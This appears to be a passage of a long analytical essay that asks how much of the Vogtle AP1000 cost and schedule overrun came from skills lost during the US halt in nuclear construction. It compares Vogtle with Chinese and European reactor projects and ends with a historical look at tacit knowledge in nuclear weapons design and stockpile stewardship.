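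The missing skill was making large steel structures to nuclear standards, in quantity and on time. According to Miller and Skaggs, the building boom had supported many equipment suppliers, while Vogtle had only a limited number of qualified ones. The loss of suppliers therefore explains part of the problem, but the Lake Charles factory and the modules it was making were also new. Even in China, where builders were ahead of Vogtle with the same reactor, the owners departed from the standard modules, partly to suit their manufacturers' methods.

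The American nuclear industry had no established skill in mass production before the halt either. Grace recalls that Westinghouse and a shipbuilder formed a company in 1969 to make floating nuclear plants, then abandoned the idea about ten years later as demand forecasts fell. An experienced welder from the 1980s would have been useful at Lake Charles, but would not have known how to run that kind of factory.

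### Crews and supervisors new to nuclear work

By the end of the boom, some construction workers and engineers had spent more than twenty years on nuclear plants. Miller and Skaggs say that the shortage of people with that experience affected Vogtle's planning as well as its construction. The schedule depended on how much a crew could do in an hour, but the industry had no recent figures for new nuclear construction. Planners had to guess the rate, and could not tell whether crews would get faster with practice.

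Vogtle also had too few workers. In 2018, when about 7,000 people were working there, Grace told the commission that labour shortages were the project's greatest challenge. The project was partly responsible for these shortages. Roetger and Jacobs listed high staff turnover and absenteeism among the consequences of schedules that nobody could meet. At V.C. Summer, Bechtel reported low morale, said that craft workers needed to spend more of their time at the place of work, and recommended simpler work instructions. These conditions would have made even an experienced workforce less productive.

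### The cables of Unit 3

A reactor's safety equipment has several independent electrical supplies, so a single fire or fault cannot disable all of it. The standard IEEE 384 requires their cables to be kept apart. At Vogtle, for example, safety cables had to be at least an inch from ordinary cables inside switchgear cabinets.

As far as Roetger and Jacobs could establish, electricians installed the first cable that broke the standard in November 2019. Nobody filed a report for about a year, and Southern Nuclear ordered work to stop in March 2021. A search of Unit 3 found about 600 violations in 64 rooms. To correct a violation, electricians often had to disconnect a cable, pull it back, reroute it and reconnect it, and engineers then had to retest the equipment. Hundreds of electricians moved from Unit 4 to help. In November 2021, the NRC finalized two findings against Southern Nuclear and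 increased its oversight of Unit 3.

The company's investigators concluded that the people responsible for the electrical work did not know enough to identify all the requirements, which were spread through several layers of design documents. The requirements were all written down, but each crew needed someone who knew where to look and what mattered. The licence used the 1981 edition of the standard, so electricians and inspectors on the last plants of the boom had probably worked to similar rules. Of all the failures at Vogtle, this one is the most likely to reflect the loss of a skill that builders had before the halt.

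The same investigation also points to another cause. The NRC's special inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), quotes the company's conclusion that the root cause was "a culture across the construction organization where standards were not being followed or enforced". Southern Nuclear had listed cable separation as a possible problem when it took over in 2017, and its quality inspectors noticed some faults on their rounds, though they missed others. When they found a fault, they usually told the crew what to fix. Inspectors carried out about 40,000 inspections between 2018 and 2020 but wrote only about 50 formal reports, so managers could not see that the same mistakes kept happening.

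### Records as part of the work

On a nuclear site, a job is not finished until the company can prove it was done correctly. The proof is in a work package, which contains the instructions for the job and the signatures of the people who did and checked it. When Southern Nuclear took over Vogtle, it inherited about 11,000 packages that nobody had properly closed. Four years later, Unit 3 had another large backlog of unclosed packages.

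Poor paperwork can also cause bad workmanship, as it did with the racks that hold Unit 3's emergency batteries. In 2020 the company found badly seated nuts, loose connections and missing cross-braces. The manufacturer's manual explained how to fit these parts, but Vogtle's work instructions and inspection forms did not give specific criteria. Staff who spotted mistakes corrected them without writing a report, as the cable inspectors had done. A crew that had built such racks before might have managed with the same instructions, much as an experienced laser builder could manage with Collins's circuit diagram.

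Planners and quality inspectors who had worked through the boom would have known how to write and check such records, though TVA's trouble with the NRC in 1985 suggests that not all of them did it well. Some of the industry still knew how to keep records after the halt, since operating plants also have to report and correct faults. But NRC inspectors noticed that Southern Nuclear had taken its definition of a serious fault from a fleet-wide procedure, which made sense for running reactors but did not allow for the particular problems of building one.

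### Trouble in testing

Before loading fuel, engineers heat and pressurise a new reactor to its normal operating conditions, using only the pumps. Southern Nuclear allowed 45 days for this at Unit 3, but it took 93. As parts warmed, they expanded and pressed against one another, and several systems failed because nobody had fully tested them.

Engineers also had to find leaks in the pool that would hold used fuel. They filled it with water and pumped air into channels behind the welds, so that bubbles would reveal any leaks. When none appeared, the test lead doubled the pressure from 30 to 60 pounds per square inch without proper review or approval. This bent the floor panels so badly that the company had to replace them. Roetger and Jacobs say an analysis would have shown the danger. The lead either lacked the judgement of an experienced test engineer or did not follow the procedure meant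 to compensate for that.

Unit 3 met all the conditions of its licence in July 2022, according to NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document, Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, but it took another year to enter service. Even at this late stage, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, pipes in one of the new units vibrated during testing because nobody had installed important braces.

Some of the failures in testing had little to do with nuclear work. The company struggled to switch on its main transformers, for example, and Roetger and Jacobs found about forty reports of problems with them. They pointed out that all large power plants have similar equipment. Americans kept building gas-fired plants throughout the nuclear halt, so lost nuclear expertise is a poor explanation for these problems.

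### Who blamed the halt

Roetger and Jacobs, who monitored the project, mainly blamed management. In 2017 Georgia Power estimated what the project would cost if it finished up to 33 months behind the schedule at the time. By late 2021 the expected delay was still within that range, but the cost was $1.7 billion above the worst-case estimate. Because delay alone could not explain the increase, the monitors attributed most of it to how managers had run the site. They argued that the company had chased testing milestones on an impossible schedule and postponed unfinished work. This does not rule out a lack of expertise, because slow or careless work by inexperienced crews would also count as poor site performance.

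Miller and Skaggs gave the halt much more weight. They described the shortage of nuclear workers and suppliers as a risk that came with building the first new plant in almost thirty years, and defended the ambitious schedule by saying that each month saved was worth $90 million to $100 million. Georgia Power was paying for their account, in which much of the overrun was nobody's fault, but the company did not ask customers to pay for correcting the cables.

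Commentators gave other explanations. Grace blamed the expense of the design, the cancellation of other orders, and limited nuclear labour and expertise, without estimating how much each had contributed. Rod Adams, a supporter of nuclear power, disagreed that the industry had become incapable. In the American Nuclear Society's *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* (2014), he blamed a 2009 rule that required new reactors to withstand the impact of an aircraft. The rule forced Westinghouse to redesign the AP1000's outer shield building after the owners had signed contracts and manufacturers had begun making parts. Adams had seen no serious shortage of workers at Vogtle, but he was writing years before the cable and testing failures.

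Bechtel's auditors fell somewhere between these positions, according to a press story that RT Specialty reposted as *Secret Bechtel Report Details 'Significant' Problems at V.C. Summer Nuclear Project*. They thought some difficulty was to be expected with a new type of reactor in a country that had not built one for decades. But they also found fundamental problems with the contract and management, which the owners would have to solve no matter how experienced their workers were.

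## How much of Vogtle's overrun came from lost expertise

Vogtle's builders were working on a new design after a long halt, and either fact could explain a large overrun. In *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, written for the US Department of Energy, Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute the unfinished drawings to the new design, the shortage of experienced workers to the halt, and the trouble with suppliers to both.

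At a briefing in March 2024, Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blamed the overrun partly on the halt in nuclear construction. The workforce and the supply chain had both shrunk over three decades without building, he said, so "when they decided to restart, they were already behind". He also blamed underestimated costs and a tendency to start building from half-finished designs (S&P Global, 2024). The halt may have contributed to those problems too, since a company that has built no reactors for decades has little to base an estimate on and few people who can tell how much of a design is still missing.

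If the halt was the main cause of Vogtle's overrun, countries that never stopped building reactors should have had much smaller overruns. American costs should also have been under control before the halt, and work at Vogtle should have improved quickly once crews had some practice.

### Other causes inside the project

A good deal of Vogtle's delay was an error in the forecast, because the plan assumed a faster pace than experienced crews had usually managed. The owners planned to build each reactor in about four years, from the first structural concrete to commercial operation. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compare two cost models of an American reactor entering service in 1987, when builders had plenty of recent practice. The well-run version took 72 months and the median version took 98. Vogtle Unit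 3 took 124 months, about 76 longer than planned but only 26 longer than the median reactor of 1987. The AP1000 was supposed to be simpler to build, so it was reasonable to hope for some improvement on the 1987 times.

The interest that built up during the delay cannot explain the rise in Vogtle's overnight cost, which excludes interest. Spangler and colleagues put that cost at $15,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2024 dollars, against about $7,000 for a first plant of this type built without any mistakes. Inflation explains little of the overrun. They calculate that the project cost 150% more than planned before adjusting for inflation and 128% more after.

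They also estimate that Westinghouse's bankruptcy and the pandemic together added 13 to 16 months and about $600 per kilowatt. The $600 is less than a tenth of the gap between $7,000 and $15,000, and the overruns helped cause the bankruptcy.

Regulation was a heavy burden. The owners submitted 195 requests to amend the licence, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*. By mid-2022 the regulator had spent 143,000 hours on inspections, according to Roberts, who wrote on behalf of the project in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*. Spangler and colleagues plotted the amendment requests by date and found them spread across almost the whole construction period. But many were necessary because engineers were still changing a design that the licence had already fixed. The same rules would have caused much less delay if the design had been finished.

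Rod Adams's complaint about the aircraft-impact rule, in his column for the American Nuclear Society, is easier to check because China's first four AP1000s kept the original shield building. They still took about twice as long as planned. The rule may have delayed Vogtle, but the AP1000 would probably have been late without it.

The contracts gave the companies many grounds for dispute. Forsyth and colleagues describe a lawsuit over $58 million in extra excavation charges and an $800 million dispute over late regulatory approvals. Both had begun by 2012, before anyone had poured structural concrete for the reactors. Under a fixed-price contract, a builder loses money when another company's late drawings hold up its crews, so it has more incentive to sue than to help. Still, the sums in dispute at that stage were small beside an overrun of about $20 billion.

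Weak management is the hardest of these causes to separate from lost expertise. Roetger and Jacobs mainly blamed management, but running a nuclear construction site is a skill that American companies had also stopped practising.

### The same designs in other countries

Several countries with widely varying recent experience of nuclear construction built the AP1000 or the EPR, a larger Franco-German reactor, at around the same time. In the table below, the AP1000 figures come from Spangler and colleagues. The EPR figures come from Folz (2019), *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville*, an inquiry into the delayed French reactor at Flamanville. The South Korean entry draws on Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*.

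| Reactors | Gap in building | Novelty of design | Years to build: planned / actual | Cost: planned / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, US | About 35 years | First American AP1000s | 4 / just over 10 | $14bn / about $35bn |
| Sanmen 1 and 2, China | None | First AP1000s anywhere | 4.5 / about 9 | 32.4bn / 50bn yuan |
| Haiyang 1 and 2, China | None | AP1000s begun months after Sanmen's | 5 / about 9 | No published figures |
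| Shidao Bay II-1, China | None | First of an enlarged version | 4.7 / 5.3 | No published final cost |
| Later Chinese units | None | Revised AP1000 | About 4.7 / unfinished in mid-2025 | $5.6bn estimate for one pair |
| Taishan 1 and 2, China | None | EPRs begun after the European ones | 4.3 / 9.2 and 9.4 | 60bn / 95bn yuan |
| Flamanville 3, France | 16 years | First French EPR | 4.5 / over 15 (2019 forecast) | €3.3bn / €12.4bn (2019 forecast) |
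| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | About 14 years across Europe | First EPR anywhere | 4 / nearly 15 (2019 forecast) | €3bn bid |
| South Korea | None | Various designs | Quicker than the world median since 1990 | Few independently checked figures |

The European forecasts date from October 2019, and both projects slipped further.

China is the best test of how much the halt mattered, because it had been building reactors steadily for about twenty years. Even with experienced crews, its first four AP1000s took between 8.6 and 9.4 years. Engineers had to revise the design, redesign and retest the reactor's coolant pumps, and respond to new safety standards after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

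Vogtle Unit 3 took 10.3 years, only one or two years longer than the Chinese reactors. Without the months that Spangler and colleagues attribute to the bankruptcy and the pandemic, it would have taken about nine years, the same as in China. On this measure, the American halt appears to have added very little time. But the Americans ought to have been faster, because Sanmen started about four years before Vogtle and they could have learned from China's mistakes.

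The difference looks larger in cost. Sanmen went 54% over budget and Vogtle about 150%. Chinese wages are much lower, so the percentages are a better comparison than the total costs, but they still depend on how realistic each budget was.

In China's second series of AP1000-type reactors, which began in 2019, crews reached the early milestones in 48% less time on average than in the first. For example, they needed 797 days to put the top on the steel containment vessel, compared with 1,641 days before. By mid-2025 only one reactor in the series was complete, so later stages could still go badly. Crews had more practice, but designers had also fixed known faults, and Chinese suppliers were making more of the parts. Even so, such a large improvement within the same industry means that much of the original delay must have come from the newness of the design.

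South Korea has also kept building, and has generally finished its reactors faster than the world median, which fits the view that continuous practice helps. But Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that costs in South Korea, Japan and China have rarely been independently verified, so it is hard to say how much money continuity saves.

Taishan's two EPRs took a little over nine years each to build, while the forecasts for the EPRs at Flamanville and Olkiluoto had reached about fifteen. The gap in building therefore seems to have added one or two years for the AP1000 and nearly six for the EPR.

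The order in which countries started may explain part of this discrepancy. China built the first AP1000s and met the design's problems before Vogtle's builders did. Finland and France started the first EPRs, and Folz thinks Taishan's builders avoided some serious trouble by learning from them. So the AP1000 comparison probably understates the effect of a gap in construction, and the EPR comparison probably overstates it. Taishan also had a roomier site and a project team that was there from the start and kept the same leaders throughout.

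### What Folz found at Flamanville

EDF, the French state-controlled utility, commissioned Jean-Martin Folz in July 2019 to explain why its Flamanville reactor was so late. He interviewed about seventy people and visited both Flamanville and Taishan. One chapter of his report is titled "Une perte de compétences généralisée" (a general loss of skills).

EDF had opened the sites for its previous series of reactors between 1984 and 1991, 16 to 24 years before Flamanville. Since then, specialists had retired and others had let their skills lapse. Maintaining the existing reactors and inspecting them every ten years had not been enough to prevent this. EDF had partly lost the ability to run a large project, and its design offices sometimes issued specifications that nobody could meet. At a Framatome factory in Chalon-Saint-Marcel that made major reactor components, a long period with too little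 work had badly damaged the staff's know-how.

The loss of skill was worst in welding, which is also the clearest example in any of these projects of a skill that faded in one country and survived in another. Flamanville had bad welds on the brackets for its main crane, on the lid of its reactor vessel and on its steam pipes. Folz thought that some companies were not competent to do the work and that there was a shortage of qualified welders. China had meanwhile kept its welders busy and trained more of them.

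In the early 2000s EDF did not immediately need more electricity, but it wanted to build one new reactor, partly to preserve the industry's skills until it had to replace its older plants. The industry had already lost many of those skills by the time work began.

The French nuclear regulator, ASN, had reached a similar view a few months before Folz, attributing the project's difficulties mainly to a loss of experience in carrying out major projects (Dalton, 2019, *Significant Amount Of Work Remains Before Fuel Loading, Says Regulator*). After Folz's inquiry, EDF drew up a plan to restore its standards, and ASN approved of its general direction.

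Folz thought lost skills were only part of the explanation. He devoted as much attention to an unrealistic budget and schedule, an unfinished design, changing rules for pressure equipment, poor relations with contractors and confused management. EDF had no full-time project director until 2015. When the first concrete was poured, its managers believed they had done 40% of the engineering and had about 3 million hours left. Total engineering hours eventually passed 20 million.

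He also compared the 54-month schedule with EDF's record on its previous series of reactors. Chooz B1, the first of the series and then a new type, had taken 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading, even though French crews were near the end of a long building programme and had plenty of practice. Civaux 2, the last of the series, had taken 98 months.

### Rising costs before the halt

American nuclear costs were already rising steeply while builders were busy. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined 107 American reactors and found that the cost of a new one more than doubled each time the industry doubled its total capacity. This is a progress ratio of 215%, compared with the 80% Wright found for aircraft, where costs fell as production grew.

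If companies kept switching to more expensive reactors, average costs could have risen even while each design got cheaper to build. The researchers therefore looked separately at the four standard designs that American companies had built in large numbers. Costs rose for all four, and the first plant built was the cheapest in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

They then divided the cost of one standard reactor into 61 accounts. Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 1987. These cover engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and other support, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. The federal cost database behind this analysis listed several explanations in 1988, including new safety rules, constant design changes, rework and low morale. Most of these problems recurred at Vogtle or V.C.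 Summer, but a shortage of experienced reactor builders could not explain them in the 1980s.

The researchers also studied containment buildings, the airtight structures around reactors. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase in cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. After 1987, the largest contribution came from the AP1000's steel shell, which was five times as thick as the old steel lining. Westinghouse's designers chose the thicker shell, and experienced crews would have needed the extra steel too. However, the materials and labour for this building make up only a few per cent of a plant's cost, so the same shares may not apply to the rest of the plant.

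The halt may have reduced labour productivity. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American crews installed steel and concrete at a third to a half of the rate assumed in the industry's planning guides. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, they installed steel at a quarter to a third of that rate, and concrete at a thirteenth to an eighth. Most of the steel shortfall therefore existed before the halt, while the concrete shortfall became far worse. Eash-Gates and colleagues mention gaps in skills and training, and extra quality checks on the AP1000's modules, as possible reasons.

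Experienced workers could be very unproductive too. In interviews from the earlier period, craft labourers said they got nothing done for 75% of their scheduled hours. They were often waiting for tools or materials, or trying to work in areas that other trades had already filled.

The two cost models from 1987 show how much projects could differ even without a halt. Construction cost $2.53 billion before interest in the median model and $1.46 billion in the well-run one. Spangler and colleagues give $5,830 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars for well-run American plants of the period. If the same ratio applies, a median plant would cost about $10,000 per kilowatt today, or two-thirds of what Vogtle cost. The new design, the halt and everything else that had changed since 1987 would then account for about a third of Vogtle's cost.

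### From Unit 3 to Unit 4

Vogtle's second new reactor, Unit 4, cost about 20% less than its first, Unit 3, according to a Department of Energy estimate cited by Spangler and colleagues. Julie Kozeracki, a senior adviser at the department, put the saving at about 30% in March 2024, shortly before Unit 4 was finished. A 20% saving from the first unit to the second is what Wright's curve would predict.

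| Measure | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Test at normal operating heat and pressure | 94 days | 42 days |
| Direct inspection by the NRC | 34,400 hours | 19,100 hours |
| Requests for help from engineers | — | About 50% fewer |
| Time to complete main tests | — | 38–76% less |

Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* quotes Southern Company's chief executive giving the test times. Unit 4's test took slightly less than the 45 days the company had originally allowed for Unit 3's.

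Dates alone would not have revealed this improvement. Spangler and colleagues compared how long each reactor took between construction milestones and found no consistent gain. The two reactors shared a workforce, so trouble on Unit 3 took people away from Unit 4. Labour hours for each task would be a better measure of learning, but the companies have not published them.

Some of the saving on Unit 4 did not require anyone to become more skilled, because engineers had to finish the drawings and win most of the licence amendments only once. The faster testing is harder to explain this way. Unit 4's test took less than half as long as Unit 3's, and neither the contracts nor the regulations can account for the difference, because the same company tested both reactors under the same licensing system. Staff had learned what went wrong on a hot AP1000, and they fixed or avoided it the second time.

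This is good evidence that inexperience was expensive at Unit 3. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the halt, because even a crew with long experience of building reactors would have been new to the AP1000. The results suggest that people can acquire some missing know-how quickly when they repeat a job soon afterwards.

### Why nobody has a single percentage

Cost studies usually break down an overrun by what happened on site or by which company was responsible. In Spangler and colleagues' model, eliminating rework would have cut Vogtle's overnight cost by 35%, and better labour productivity would have cut it by another 16%. Neither figure measures lost expertise. A crew may have to redo a wall because its members were inexperienced, but also because the drawing was unfinished or a manager told them to start too early.

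Forsyth and colleagues use the two 1987 cost models to estimate who was responsible for the difference in cost. They attribute 41% of it to designers and managers, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. These shares depend heavily on their assumptions. When they lower the subcontractors' assumed competence from medium-high to medium, the subcontractors' share rises from 26% to 38%. Both models describe reactors from before the halt, so the exercise could not have measured the halt's effect.

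EDF's accounts for Flamanville also have no category for lost skills, although bad welding could have added to both the delays and the mishaps they list. The utility attributed 35% of the increase in the cost of its contracts to larger quantities and added work, 12% to regulation, 15% to delay, and 38% to mishaps and the difficulties of building the first of a series.

The causes also made each other worse. Experienced electricians might have noticed a mistake in an unfinished drawing, and a complete drawing might have been enough to guide inexperienced electricians. Correcting either problem could have prevented the same rework, so the savings from each, estimated separately, would add up to more than the overrun.

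A good test would need a country that stopped building reactors for decades and then returned to a familiar design. The closest American example is Watts Bar Unit 2, which took TVA another nine years to finish even though a reactor of the same design was already running beside it. That suggests a long gap can cause problems even when the design isn't new, but the builders also had to work with decades-old construction.

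The comparison with China gives rough limits on how much the halt contributed to Vogtle's overruns. If the first Chinese AP1000s show how long the design would have taken without a halt, the halt accounts for at most 15% to 27% of Unit 3's delay, and possibly none after excluding the bankruptcy and the pandemic. If Sanmen's 54% cost overrun is normal for a first AP1000, about three-fifths of Vogtle's cost overrun is left to explain. American management, contracts and regulation also contributed to that remainder, so the halt's share should be smaller.

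On this evidence, lost expertise probably caused a substantial part of Vogtle's overrun, but less than half. The new and unfinished design is more likely to have been the largest cause. If lost expertise includes the ability to manage a nuclear project, one could reasonably argue that its share was higher, and the French experience would support that argument.

### The gap since April 2024

Unit 4 entered service in April 2024, and American builders had no other AP1000 project ready to take its crews. Don Grace recalled in Power Magazine that companies had originally planned to build fourteen AP1000s in the United States. When most of the orders disappeared, the factory that was supposed to make their modules did too.

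Nobody appears to have published data on where Vogtle's workers went or which suppliers stayed in the business. Most of the construction workers must at least have left the site. By October 2026 the gap had lasted two and a half years. An organisation that lost experience at the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed would have about 30% of it left by then, while one that kept 90% a year would have 77%. The completed design should last much longer than the experience.

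Spangler and colleagues allowed for an idle period after Vogtle in their more cautious forecast. They expected the next pair of American AP1000s to take seven years and cost $10,000 per kilowatt, about 30% less than Vogtle. In a second forecast, modelled on China, the cost fell by about 60%. That forecast assumed the industry would work almost perfectly, build on the same site and retain everything it had learned, which they thought unlikely in the United States. They warned that costs would keep falling only if companies avoided long gaps between projects.

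Interest in the AP1000 has grown since then. Kozeracki said in 2024 that her most serious recent conversations with utilities had been about building more AP1000s. In 2026, Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* reported that more than a dozen states were reconsidering nuclear power. An industry representative told the outlet that rising electricity demand was making large reactors, including AP1000s, more attractive. South Carolina has also discussed restarting V.C. Summer. But the projects furthest along were smaller reactors of other types, such as TerraPower's in Wyoming, which will give builders nuclear experience but little practice with the AP1000.

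Foreign orders may help preserve some of the knowledge. By mid-2025 Poland, Bulgaria and Ukraine had contracts for fourteen AP1000s between them, and India had selected the design for six more. If those projects go ahead, they could keep Westinghouse's engineers and some of its suppliers in practice, but they would do less to maintain the skills of the electricians and welders who learned the job in Georgia.

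## Weapons design skill since nuclear testing stopped

Crews at Vogtle found out which skills they lacked when their foundations and cables failed inspection. American weapons designers have had no comparable check since 1992, because the United States has not exploded a nuclear device since then. Outsiders cannot judge from a warhead whether its designers are as good as their predecessors, and the designers themselves may not know. The debate over how much skill has been lost therefore rests on indirect evidence, starting with how designers acquired their skills.

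### The case for uninvention

In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Most experts at the time assumed that nobody could forget how to make the bomb, and one group of American defence scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence of tacit knowledge in the history of the first bomb, in designers' descriptions of their work, and in the experience of countries that built bombs later.

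The physicists who planned the first bomb expected its design to be a small job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of Los Alamos, thought three experienced theorists and about three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn a colleague drew up plans for a laboratory of 43 people. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy once factories had made enough plutonium. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had also taken on plutonium purification, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill had turned out to matter as much as nuclear physics.

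By the late 1980s, the laboratories had computer programs, called codes, of 100,000 to a million lines for predicting how a weapon would behave. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, and the designers among them insisted that the codes were inadequate, which suggests that not all the knowledge they needed was explicit. Important physics was missing, and designers had to adjust the codes to match past tests. They considered a prediction of a weapon's explosive power pretty good if it was within 25% of the result. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers learnt when to trust a code by making predictions for years and seeing how they turned out.

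A newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Senior designers taught younger ones by working with them and reviewing their proposals. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another counted about seventy.

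Factories also relied on these designers. A weapon has thousands of parts, and some get nicked or scratched during manufacture. The plants reported the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered, because nobody could have written rules in advance for every case. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

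Having plans did not enable the Soviet Union to build a bomb quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of an American bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. The work still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led it, asked for seventy people, and officials questioned why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

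Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory after an American law ended cooperation in 1946. Early plans for a British atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff, covering both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. It had also given up on making an exact copy of the American bomb.

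The dates in this table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Had people from an earlier design team | Tried to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

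Later programmes had similar trouble. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, but that Pakistan had still needed several years to master an important part of it. Iraq bought much of the equipment and software that earlier programmes had to develop themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found that Iraq had no final design and too few skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the work back.

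### What this evidence leaves open

Many designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to emphasise their own judgment, because one of the best arguments against a ban was that no computer could replace a designer who had learnt from tests. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, acknowledged that the importance of tacit knowledge is always open to debate and that people's views on it tend to follow their interests. But laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny that judgment mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who had an interest in claiming that their codes were sufficient.

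The interviewees had also spent most of their careers on highly refined weapons with little room for error. Larger, simpler weapons tolerate more error, so designing them takes less judgment. A country that could no longer design a modern warhead might still be able to design a crude one. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a much quicker route to a crude weapon than any national programme had taken.

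The times in the table are hard to interpret because all of these countries had to make nuclear material as well as design a bomb. Making the material usually took far more people and money, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Britain also fits the argument poorly, because it had the most people with direct experience but took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. Part of the reason was that other British organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff. The first tests by these countries also all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the work is so hard to learn without a teacher.

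An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s bears more directly on what documents can provide. To find out whether a country with no weapons experience could design a bomb, the laboratory gave the job to physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Three took part in all, using only open sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable.

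This result counts against the strongest version of the uninvention argument, since a few capable people did recreate a basic design from public knowledge. But they built nothing, and when they needed the result of an experiment, they described it and Livermore's staff told them what would have happened. They therefore avoided most of the practical work that had occupied thousands of people at Los Alamos. Their success is also weak evidence about the modern warheads the United States has to maintain.

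In all of these cases, a group was acquiring a skill for the first time, so none shows a group losing a skill it had stopped using. The closest MacKenzie and Spinardi came to evidence of forgetting was a three-year pause.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States voluntarily stopped testing in 1958 and resumed in 1961. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers had relied more on their computer programs during the moratorium and had come to trust them too much. Some senior people left towards the end of the moratorium. One interviewee said that young staff "really believe" their calculations when the old-timers have gone. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, and this finding put many of the country's weapons in doubt.

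Designers became worse at judging how far to trust a calculation. They could have remained excellent at physics and programming while becoming overconfident, and nothing in their daily work would have alerted them. This kind of skill may be lost much faster than a whole generation of experts. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists largely of a few people's recollections from about thirty years later, when some of their colleagues were campaigning against another halt.

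In 1993, Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss the laboratory's future. Several feared that the same thing would happen again. One predicted that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs. The group also raised the possibility that a country unable to test should give up designing and certifying nuclear weapons, and according to the record of the meeting, nobody disagreed.

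### How stockpile stewardship works

The government instead paid the laboratories to manage without tests. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* describes the turning point as a two-day meeting that was going badly for the laboratory directors. On the second afternoon, one of them said that the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable if they got the same resources for not testing as they had for testing. Stockpile stewardship began at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion. The laboratories built powerful machines for non-nuclear experiments, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore.

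In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), former weapons designer George Miller describes how the system works. He draws on a career in which he was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests in the 1970s and later became Livermore's director.

The process starts with surveillance, in which staff inspect old warheads for changes in their materials. They can measure the effect of some changes directly, such as the ageing of explosives. For others, they compare old and new samples or run smaller-scale experiments. They use the results to improve a computer model, which they have also checked against records of past nuclear tests. They use it to estimate how much a change would affect the weapon. Designers then compare that effect with the weapon's margin, which is how far its expected performance is from failure. Where they can, they also modify weapons to increase the margin.

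Every year, design teams present their findings to their laboratory's director. A team from the other design laboratory and an internal "red team", whose job is to look for mistakes, review the same evidence independently. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command then each give the president an assessment that covers whether a nuclear test is necessary. So far, they have concluded that it isn't.

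Miller thinks the laboratories now understand their weapons better than they ever did during testing. Their computers are about ten million times as powerful as they were thirty years ago. Designers used to adjust a code separately for different tests, sometimes even for tests within one family of weapons. The newer codes can reproduce the results of whole categories of tests, often without much adjustment, although no single approach matches all of them. Researchers have also explained why calculations in the 1960s made it look as if energy was going missing in nuclear tests.

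Stewardship has therefore made some tacit knowledge explicit. In the past, an experienced designer had to know which number in a code to adjust. In some cases, a newcomer can now use a physical model that makes the adjustment unnecessary. This is a gain, but Miller himself says that expert judgment is still the basis of every assessment, as it was when the laboratories could test.

He also thinks people exaggerate what tests could prove. There were never enough tests to establish reliability statistically, and the tested device nearly always differed from the weapon in service. Designers rarely got much detail about what had happened inside the device.

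Miller helped to develop stewardship and ran a laboratory that depends on it, so he is not a neutral judge. But he has changed his mind about testing. In March 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits, partly because it had not found a way to prevent "the erosion of nuclear weapon expertise and judgement". Most of the successes he now cites are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check them. He recommends a new external review with access to all the data, and says the last one was in 1999.

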